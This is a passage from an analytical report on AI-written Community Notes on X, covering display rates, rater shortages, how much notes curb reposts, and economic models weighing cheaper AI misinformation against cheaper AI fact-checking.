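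*AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), an outside analysis by the R Street Institute, a think tank, covered all AI writers and found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones in a sample from September 2025 to March 2026. These figures seem to contradict Li and Bakker's display rates, probably mostly because the two studies used different comparison groups. The think tank counted every human note, including notes on obscure posts that few people would ever rate, while Li and Bakker counted human notes only on posts that their AI writer had also chosen.

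### X's own AI writer

X's Community Notes team built the Community Writer, which is now the most productive AI writer. It has the same public access and limits as outside writers. Miller and colleagues measured its performance over four weeks in June 2026.

| | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes rated helpful and displayed | 52% |
| Views of displayed notes | 55% |
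| Ratings used | 22% |

It uses few ratings partly because it chooses posts carefully. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a displayed note and skips many others. Another checks incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. The 22% therefore reflects choosing posts well and deleting notes quickly, as well as good writing. Skipping posts that few people will rate saves volunteers' time but leaves those posts without a correction.

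Unlike Li and Bakker's system, the Community Writer also has a timing advantage. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. Since early notes gather more ratings, some of its success may come from speed rather than quality.

Miller and colleagues report that X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer started a year earlier. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Their figures suggest that AI notes have replaced some human notes, although they call AI writing "additive". For every 100 notes X displayed a day before the first AI writer started, it displayed 186 in September 2026. If the Community Writer wrote 52% of those, as it did in June, it wrote 97, and everyone else, including other AI writers, wrote 89. Human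 output would then have fallen by at least 11%, perhaps because people saw an adequate AI note and didn't bother to write their own. This estimate is approximate because it applies a June share to a September total.

The authors built the system they evaluated and chose how to measure it. But X publishes the notes and ratings, and SpaceXAI has released the Community Writer's code, so outsiders can check much of the work. Indicator had already calculated that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

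### Too few people to rate the notes

AI can write notes much faster than volunteers can rate them. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will display it, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer. A program that doubled the number of drafts without attracting more raters would mostly add to the backlog of undecided notes.

The R Street Institute estimates that 7,040 AI notes in its data were stuck for lack of ratings, and that about 6,193 of them would have succeeded if enough people had rated them. That would have more than doubled the number of AI notes on display. The estimate assumes that each writer's waiting notes would succeed at the same rate as the writer's notes that had received a verdict. This is probably too optimistic, because volunteers choose which notes to rate and may skip those that don't seem useful.

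Waiting longer often doesn't help undecided notes. Laprevotte identified 178,783 of them with enough support to be displayed if more ratings of the same kind came in. Of the older ones, 44% received no ratings from established contributors after their first day.

In February 2026 X introduced "collaborative notes", another way to combine AI speed with human knowledge. Grok writes a draft, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analyzed 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Revision generally improved the notes, especially after someone had challenged the draft's main claim.

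X displayed collaborative notes less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, and took longer to reach a verdict on them. De and colleagues identify a shortage of ratings as a main obstacle. Collaborative notes mostly covered posts that had no other kind of note, so the comparison doesn't prove that collaboration makes notes worse.

### How much notes reduce spread

People share a post less once a note appears under it. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) matched posts that had a displayed note with similar posts whose proposed notes stayed hidden. Displayed notes reduced further reposts by 62% on average, and the reduction grew from 39% in the first hour to 68% in the twelfth. Users also deleted 17.3% of the posts with displayed notes, compared with 9.8% of the matched posts. In *Community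 Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) found that notes reduced reposts by 46%.

These figures cover only reposts after the note appears. In the data from Chuai and colleagues, posts with displayed notes received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours, but the median note took 18 hours to appear. Over a post's whole life, Slaughter and colleagues found a reduction of only 11.6%. The two results are related in a simple way:

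reduction over the post's life = share of reposts still to come × reduction after the note appears

Dividing 11.6% by 46.1% implies that about a quarter of the reposts were still to come when a note appeared. This fits earlier findings, cited by Laprevotte, that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If notes had appeared when half the reposts were still to come, the same 46% drop would have reduced the total by 23%. Notes that took longer than 47 hours had almost no effect.

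AI writers can shorten only part of the delay. The median post in X's largest feed was about three hours old in June 2026. In the R Street Institute's earlier data, AI notes that reached a verdict took a median of six hours, about the same as human notes. Adding these medians gives roughly nine hours, which is faster than before, but half the reposts have typically happened by then.

Most misleading posts also never get a note. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue sampled widely shared false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024 and found visible notes on only 10%, which appeared after an average delay of 46 hours. If notes appeared on 10% of misleading posts and each reduced its post's total reposts by 11.6%, reposts of all misleading posts would fall by about 1.2%. With 86% more notes on similar posts, the reduction would be about 2.2%.

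That estimate is rough, and probably too low because posts with displayed notes tend to spread more than other posts. But it helps explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the program reduced overall engagement with misleading posts. Counting reposts also misses part of the benefit, because someone who reads a false post with a note underneath may reject the claim even if they never intended to share it.

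### Displaying notes by precedent

Laprevotte's paper proposes a way to display more notes without asking volunteers for more ratings. The rule compares the support for a new note with the support that earlier notes had when the algorithm approved them. It uses four measures, each taken separately for the two political camps:

- the strength of support, after allowing for how generous each rater usually is;
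- the strength of opposition;
- the number of raters;
- the number of raters with strongly partisan records.

A new note qualifies if it does at least as well as five notes that X previously displayed on all eight resulting numbers. It does not qualify if any rejected note did as well or better on all eight. The new note also needs a minimum amount of support, and it must still qualify when one imaginary, strongly negative rating is added. Notes are compared by their ratings rather than their subject matter, so a note about a vaccine can qualify based on earlier notes about football.

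Laprevotte applied the rule to 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule approved 75.4% of the notes that X had displayed and another 35,945 that X had not. Using it alongside X's existing method would have increased the number of displayed notes by 39%. The main benefit is that more posts would get a note. For notes that both methods approved, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster, which would make little difference to most posts.

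The additional notes were nearly as good as the notes X had displayed. X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate a note, which avoids relying on people who came across the post themselves. When these users gave a clear verdict, it was favorable 85.8% of the time for the additional notes and 90.8% of the time for the displayed ones.

In Laprevotte's tests of the rule, one established account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under the current system. But five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes displayed, up from 4.0%. This might help propaganda operations that already run many accounts, although new accounts would need time to build up a rating record. The tests replayed old ratings, so they can't show how people would have rated a note if they had seen it displayed earlier.

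### Helpful and true

X displays notes that raters find helpful, which doesn't guarantee that the notes are true, though they often are. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of the community notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But that study predates AI writers and covers a subject with plenty of authoritative sources.

In Li and Bakker's study, raters who had reservations about a note selected incorrectness as a reason about equally often for AI and human notes (24.0% and 22.6%), so the results don't show that AI notes are more accurate. Those raters were less likely to call the AI notes biased or speculative. The AI notes also cited more reliable outlets, such as Reuters and the BBC, whereas the human notes often linked to other posts on X. Better sources make a note easier to verify, but a writer can still misread them.

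The AI writers' clearest weakness was writing notes on posts that didn't need them. Among raters with reservations, 36.6% gave this as a reason for AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker found that their system often took jokes, satire and opinions literally. In one of the R Street Institute's examples, an AI correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

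Training a model on ratings could make its notes more likely to be rated helpful without making them more accurate. SpaceXAI gave one of the Community Writer's two writing models extra training on what people had previously found helpful, and a separate model rejects drafts that seem unlikely to be rated helpful. This should improve tone and relevance, but it could also reward notes that merely sound convincing. In the conspiracy experiments, participants rated a chatbot's misleading arguments as stronger than its accurate ones. The Community Writer has one check that depends less on raters' taste, in which a model compares screenshots of the post with the pages a note cites.

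Volunteer raters catch some mistakes in AI-written notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a note that called President Trump a "private citizen" during his second term. Raters kept it off the site. But a proposed note can cause harm even if it is never approved. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note claiming that MSNBC's video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The video was new, and raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that is no longer up.

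### One company's model

The Community Writer uses versions of Grok for both of its writing models and for the model that predicts whether raters will like a draft. Grok also writes the collaborative notes and answers users who ask whether a post is true. Even Li and Bakker's independent system relied on Grok for research, because it could search posts on X and process their videos.

This makes the different checks on a post less independent than they seem. If Grok gets an event wrong, the same error could appear in its reply to a user and in the note that the Community Writer proposes. A volunteer who asks Grok whether that note is correct would be checking it with the system that made the mistake. Some human writers already use Grok as a source, and 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's sample linked to a Grok page.

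The concentration also gives SpaceXAI unusual influence, because it runs the platform, develops the model and operates the writer behind most displayed notes. The R Street Institute warned that a few large AI writers could introduce a consistent bias, or leave users with far fewer corrections if they stopped working. It wrote this when AI writers together produced 13.9% of displayed notes.

Human raters limit that influence, since a slanted note still needs support from both camps. They have less control over omissions. If Grok consistently missed one kind of falsehood, raters would have no AI draft to reject, and a correction would depend on a volunteer or another AI writer noticing it. In *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers, who saw community notes and AI note writers as support for their work rather than a replacement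 for it. AI writers also depend on fact-checkers' work, because their notes regularly cite sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact.

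## Formal models of cheaper production and cheaper checking

AI writers already propose more notes on X than volunteers can rate, and some economists expect a similar shortage of reviewers wherever people have to check what AI produces. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation keeps getting cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verification doesn't fall as quickly because it depends on human time and experience. They expect AI to produce far more than people can afford to check, and companies to profit from releasing unverified work.

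Catalini and colleagues' theory is about work in general and assumes that people do the verifying, but a chatbot can check a rumor with hardly any human time. They argue that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the two share blind spots. This is a serious problem when both rely on the same unreliable web pages, but less so when the chatbot can find a reporter's account of what happened.

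### Zhang and Zhang's model of information pollution

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, apply a similar idea to the market for information. In their model, high-quality content is accurate and takes expertise to make, while low-quality content may be false and harms readers. Producers make both from AI and skilled labor:

Q = A × [δK^ρ + (1 − δ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

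Q is output, K is the amount of AI, L is labor, A is productivity, δ is the weight on AI, and ρ determines how easily AI can replace labor. Economists usually express this ease as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, producers use about σ% more AI per unit of labor.

Zhang and Zhang assume that σ is above 1 for low-quality content and below 1 for high-quality content (σ_L > 1 > σ_H). In other words, AI can largely replace the writer of a junk article, but it only assists a reporter. A producer who chooses the cheapest mix then pays, per unit of content,

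c = (1/A) × [δ^σ × r^(1−σ) + (1 − δ)^σ × w^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

where r is the price of AI and w is the wage. A 1% fall in r lowers this cost by s%, where s is AI's share of the producer's spending. The table applies the formula to the settings in their simulation, where r is 1 and w is 8.

| | Low-quality content | High-quality content |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
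| Weight on AI (δ) | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| AI's share of spending | 88% | 27% |
| Fall in unit cost if the price of AI halves | 46% | 16% |

The assumption about σ doesn't guarantee this result, although Zhang and Zhang present it as proven. If AI were expensive enough, producers of junk would hardly use it, and a price cut would help reporters more. With these settings, that would happen only if a unit of AI cost over six times as much as a unit of labor, so the result holds here.

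The 88% figure is harder to accept because Zhang and Zhang chose the model's settings rather than measuring them. Also, in Musser's cost estimates, nearly all the money goes to the person who reviews the drafts, so the model fits unreviewed content much better.

The rest of the model is a game in three stages:

1. A platform decides how strictly to moderate and how strongly to promote each kind of content, so as to earn the most from advertising.
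2. Producers decide how much of each kind to make, given their share of the advertising money and their costs.
3. Readers see an imperfect signal of an item's quality. Each then decides whether to pay a personal checking cost to find out for certain.

When AI gets cheaper, low-quality content becomes more profitable and producers make more of it. This content takes up a larger share of readers' attention and makes the signal of quality less reliable. In a simulation with 100 producers and 300 readers, low-quality content received 57% of attention when the price of AI was 1.4, and 95% when it was 0.6.

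Zhang and Zhang also conclude, with weaker support, that cheaper AI makes society worse off. Cheaper AI also lowers the cost of good content, so welfare falls only if the harm from extra junk exceeds those savings. Their proof relies on the envelope theorem, a shortcut that works when the outcome is already the best possible, but they apply it to a market they have just shown to be inefficient. In the simulation, the price of AI had a correlation of only 0.17 with welfare, compared with −0.77 with junk's share of attention.

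### Why readers check too little

Readers in this model check less than would be best for everyone, because each puts in all the time a check takes but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a check takes three cents' worth of a reader's time. It's worth two cents to that reader and five cents in total to other people, who will see a more reliable signal. The reader won't check, although doing so would leave society four cents better off.

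Economists call something a public good when people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, argue that professional fact-checking is a public good and expect that there will be too little of it without public support. The argument applies less to a private chatbot answer, which helps others only if the reader acts on it, for example by not forwarding the story.

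### If checking gets cheaper too

Zhang and Zhang give each reader a checking cost between zero and a fixed maximum. That maximum stays the same when AI gets cheaper, so in their model AI helps people who write false news but not people who check it. Because the model leaves out any help AI gives to checkers, it can't show whether cheaper AI helps writers or checkers more.

One of their policy experiments hints at what cheaper checking, the missing half, could do. They lowered the maximum checking cost, as a subsidy might, and kept the price of AI the same.

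| | Baseline | Cheaper checking |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality content's share of attention | 77% | 61% |
| Social welfare | 78.05 | 79.29 |
| Trust | 0.312 | 0.236 |

Cheaper checking reduced junk's share by more than the stand-in for a tax on low-quality content did (66%). The paper doesn't explain why trust fell. It lists only one random seed, the number that fixes a simulation's chance events, so a welfare difference of 1.6% could be luck. A fairer test of the whole argument would make AI and checking cheaper at the same time.

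Even that test would miss one benefit of checking. In Zhang and Zhang's profit equation, a producer's income depends on advertising rates and the platform's promotion, so readers who identify a false article don't directly cost its publisher anything. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model they do. A share ω of readers can recognize every lie at no cost and ignore it, while the rest can't tell lies from truth. A lie costs θ times as much to produce as a true item, with θ between 0 and 1. If both groups of readers value news equally, the condition for nobody to publish lies simplifies to

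ω + θ > 1

Suppose lies cost 60% as much to produce as true news and 50% of readers can recognize them. These shares sum to 1.1, and lying is unprofitable when the sum is above 1. If AI halves the relative cost of lies to 30%, the sum falls to 0.8, and 82% of new content is false (using 0.5 for σ, which in this model describes how readers' attention grows with the amount of news). If AI also raises the share of discerning readers to 65%, the false share falls to 37%, and it returns to zero once more than 70% of readers are discerning. To offset each percentage point it cuts from the relative cost of lying, AI therefore has to raise the share of discerning readers by one percentage point.

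The formula overstates how much new content would be false when false content is cheap to produce. Copying a false story cost almost nothing long before language models. With θ at 0.05 and half of readers discerning, the formula gives a false share of more than 99% of new content, compared with about 5% of the news people see in Acerbi and colleagues' baseline. One likely reason for the gap is that publishers caught lying lose future readers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet leave reputation out of their model and acknowledge that adding it could matter.

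The paper calls AI's effect on ω an open question but presumes that it is negative, because AI makes lies harder to detect, chatbots make mistakes and people don't verify everything they read. Chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories in NPR's test, which suggests a positive effect for people who ask. But ω counts readers who catch every lie for free, so an imperfect chatbot that few people consult would raise it only slightly.

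Better checking could also reduce the supply of evidence. When people get answers from a chatbot instead of visiting news sites, publishers lose advertising income and produce less news. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, with illustrative settings, new reporting falls by 25%, before any further effects, if the share of reading time that goes to intermediaries such as chatbots rises from 20% to 40%. They think chatbots' mistakes currently slow this decline, because users still visit original sources. More accurate chatbots would give users less reason to do so.

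### Rumors and the incentive to check

More falsehood can also lead people to check more. Zhang and Zhang's fixed costs don't rule this out, but other economists have studied it more closely. In *Debunking Rumors in Networks*, Merlino, Pin and Tabasso (2020) model two equal groups of people who lean toward opposite answers to a question. Someone who hears a message decides how much effort to put into verifying it. If the check succeeds, they learn the truth. Otherwise, they keep their original leaning and pass it on.

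Faster communication spreads the truth and the rumor in equal proportion, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. Cheaper checking does. For one simple form of checking, and if people check both kinds of message, the ratio of true opinions to false ones is

2(1 − y)/c − 1

where y is people's initial confidence in their own side and c is the cost of checking effort, on a scale where being right is worth 1. Suppose people start out 70% confident and three-quarters of their contacts share their leaning. At a cost of 0.30, nobody checks and opinions split evenly. At 0.24, the ratio is 1.5, so the rumor's share falls from 50% to 40%. The formula stops working below about 0.225, where people would no longer have reason to keep their old view after hearing an unwelcome message they couldn't verify.

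Nearly all the improvement comes from people checking what they don't want to believe. When checking costs 0.24, they successfully verify 48% of messages that contradict their leaning and 1% of those that agree with it. Democrats on X behave this way when they ask for checks on Republicans' posts. Some Republicans ask about the same posts, but the model doesn't predict that people will check their own side.

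The same incentive limits the damage from partisans who never change their minds. When Merlino and colleagues add them to the model, everyone else checks more, enough to cancel the partisans' effect completely. In Merlino and Tabasso's *Optimal verification of (mis)information in networks*, more misinformation can even make the truth spread further, because someone who verifies a false message learns the true one. These results assume that people know roughly how common the rumor is, and that checking either reveals the truth or reveals nothing. A chatbot, however, can confidently give the wrong answer.

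Imperfect checks can make wrong decisions more likely when people copy one another. *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (2025) models firms that use the same design of machine and can run a test that sometimes proves it faulty. In one example, access to the test raised the chance that firms settled on the wrong decision from 7.7% to about 14.2% in one of the two possible situations. Decisions still became more accurate on average when both situations were equally likely.

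### When one person's checking helps a neighbor's

*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) assumes that a person's checking is more useful when the people around them check too. This is true of rating a proposed community note, but once the note appears, readers have less need to check for themselves.

In their model, each person weighs the value of accuracy against the effort. Solving their equations gives everyone the same level of checking:

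effort = (value of accuracy − drag from AI) / (c − n)

Here c is the cost of effort and n is the strength of neighbors' influence, which must be smaller than c. Suppose the numerator is 1 and c falls from 2 to 1.5. If n is 0, effort rises by a third, from 0.5 to 0.67. If n is 1, effort doubles from 1 to 2, because each person's extra checking encourages their neighbors to check more. A modest cut in the cost of checking could therefore have a large effect.

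But Bos and Bosi never let AI make that cut. AI enters the formula only as a drag, on the assumption that inaccurate AI content makes checking slower or less rewarding. The rest of their model shows how much depends on this. AI systems learn from what people say and people learn from AI, so errors can circulate. If regulators don't filter AI output, errors die out when

(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α + μ] < 1

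where δ is the share of error that checking and forgetting remove in each round, μ is the share of information that comes from AI, and α is how strongly people amplify one another's errors.

| Situation (α = 1.2) | δ | μ | Left side | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.2 | 0 | 0.96 | Die out |
| AI, same checking | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.91 | Die out |
| AI discourages checking | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.03 | Grow |
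| AI encourages checking | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.80 | Die out faster |

The term in square brackets is a weighted average of α and 1. So if errors die out without AI, they also die out with it, unless AI reduces δ. By Bos and Bosi's equations, AI can destabilize a stable society only by discouraging people from checking, although they warn that a larger role for AI requires stricter filtering. AI could have a stabilizing effect if it made checking easier.

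### A break-even calculation

None of these models uses measured values for both production and checking. In *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem”* (2025), Li asks Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet for rough calculations with plausible numbers, and suggests letting AI change both the cost of checking and its error rate. A much simpler formula than theirs is enough to show what such a calculation needs. It is an illustration, not an estimate:

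false beliefs = V × b × (1 − q × e)

- V is the number of times people view false items.
- b is the chance that a viewer believes the item without a check.
- q is the share of those views for which the viewer gets a correct check that they wouldn't have had without language models.
- e is the proportion by which a correct check reduces belief.

If language models increase V by a proportion g, the number of false beliefs stays the same when q = g / ((1 + g) × e). With 10% more views and an e of 0.3, q is 0.1 / (1.1 × 0.3), or about 30% of views.

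| Increase in false views | Coverage needed if e = 0.2 | If e = 0.3 | If e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 10% | 45% | 30% | 18% |
| 25% | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| 100% | Impossible | Impossible | 100% |

When e is 0.3, even checking every view can offset an increase of only 43%. If V doubles, no amount of coverage is enough.

AI-generated posts accounted for about 10% of the views of corrected misleading posts on X. If that share held for all false content and none of those views replaced views of older kinds of fakes, V would have risen by 11%, and checks would have to reach a third of views. If four in five of those views replaced views of other fakes, checks would have to reach only 7% of views. The result depends heavily on this replacement rate, which nobody has measured.

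The formula also assumes that people who check a story are typical viewers. If people who asked a chatbot about the story were only half as likely as the average viewer to believe it, the 30% in the example would rise to about 60%.

### Wrong checks on true news

People also check true stories, and errors in those checks can outweigh the benefit of checking false ones. In the imaginary town from earlier, residents see 9,500 true items and 500 false ones each week, and they believe 60% of the true items and 30% of the false ones. Suppose views of false items rise by 10%, which raises false beliefs to 165, and correct checks on 30% of those views bring false beliefs back down to 150.

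Now suppose residents check 30% of the true items as well, and the chatbot wrongly rejects one in ten of those. If each wrong verdict also reduces belief by 30%, residents lose about 51 true beliefs:

9,500 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 51

The residents have avoided 15 false beliefs but lost more than three times as many true ones. However, the chatbot also confirmed the true story in the other nine in ten views, or 2,565 views. If confirmation raised belief in those stories by two percentage points, it would make up for the lost true beliefs. In the GPT 5.1 experiment by He and colleagues, confirming a true headline raised trust about as much as wrongly rejecting one lowered it. If that held in the town, residents would gain about 460 true beliefs from confirmations, nine times what they lost. They would gain less if they asked only about stories they already doubted.

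### What researchers have measured

Researchers have measured some of these quantities in experiments, but the ones that depend on everyday behavior are mostly unknown.

| Quantity | Available evidence |
|---|---|
| Increase in false views (V) | AI's share of views of corrected misleading posts on X, but not how many of those views replaced others |
| Belief without a check (b) | About 30% for fake news in earlier experiments |
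| Coverage of correct checks (q) | Counts of public requests to chatbots and of notes on X, but no share of all false views |
| Effect of a correct check (e) | About 20% for conversations on conspiracy theories, among paid participants |
| Errors on true news | 9–20% of headlines, true and false together, in the GPT 5.1 experiment |
| Effect of confirming true news | About one point on a five-point trust scale in the same experiment, which had no control group |

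Coverage, q, is the hardest to measure. Chatbot companies could count how often users ask about a known false story, but they can't see how many people read it elsewhere and never asked. Platforms can count the readers but can't see the questions those readers ask chatbots privately. Estimating q would require both sets of records, or a survey that tracked both what the same people read and what they asked chatbots.
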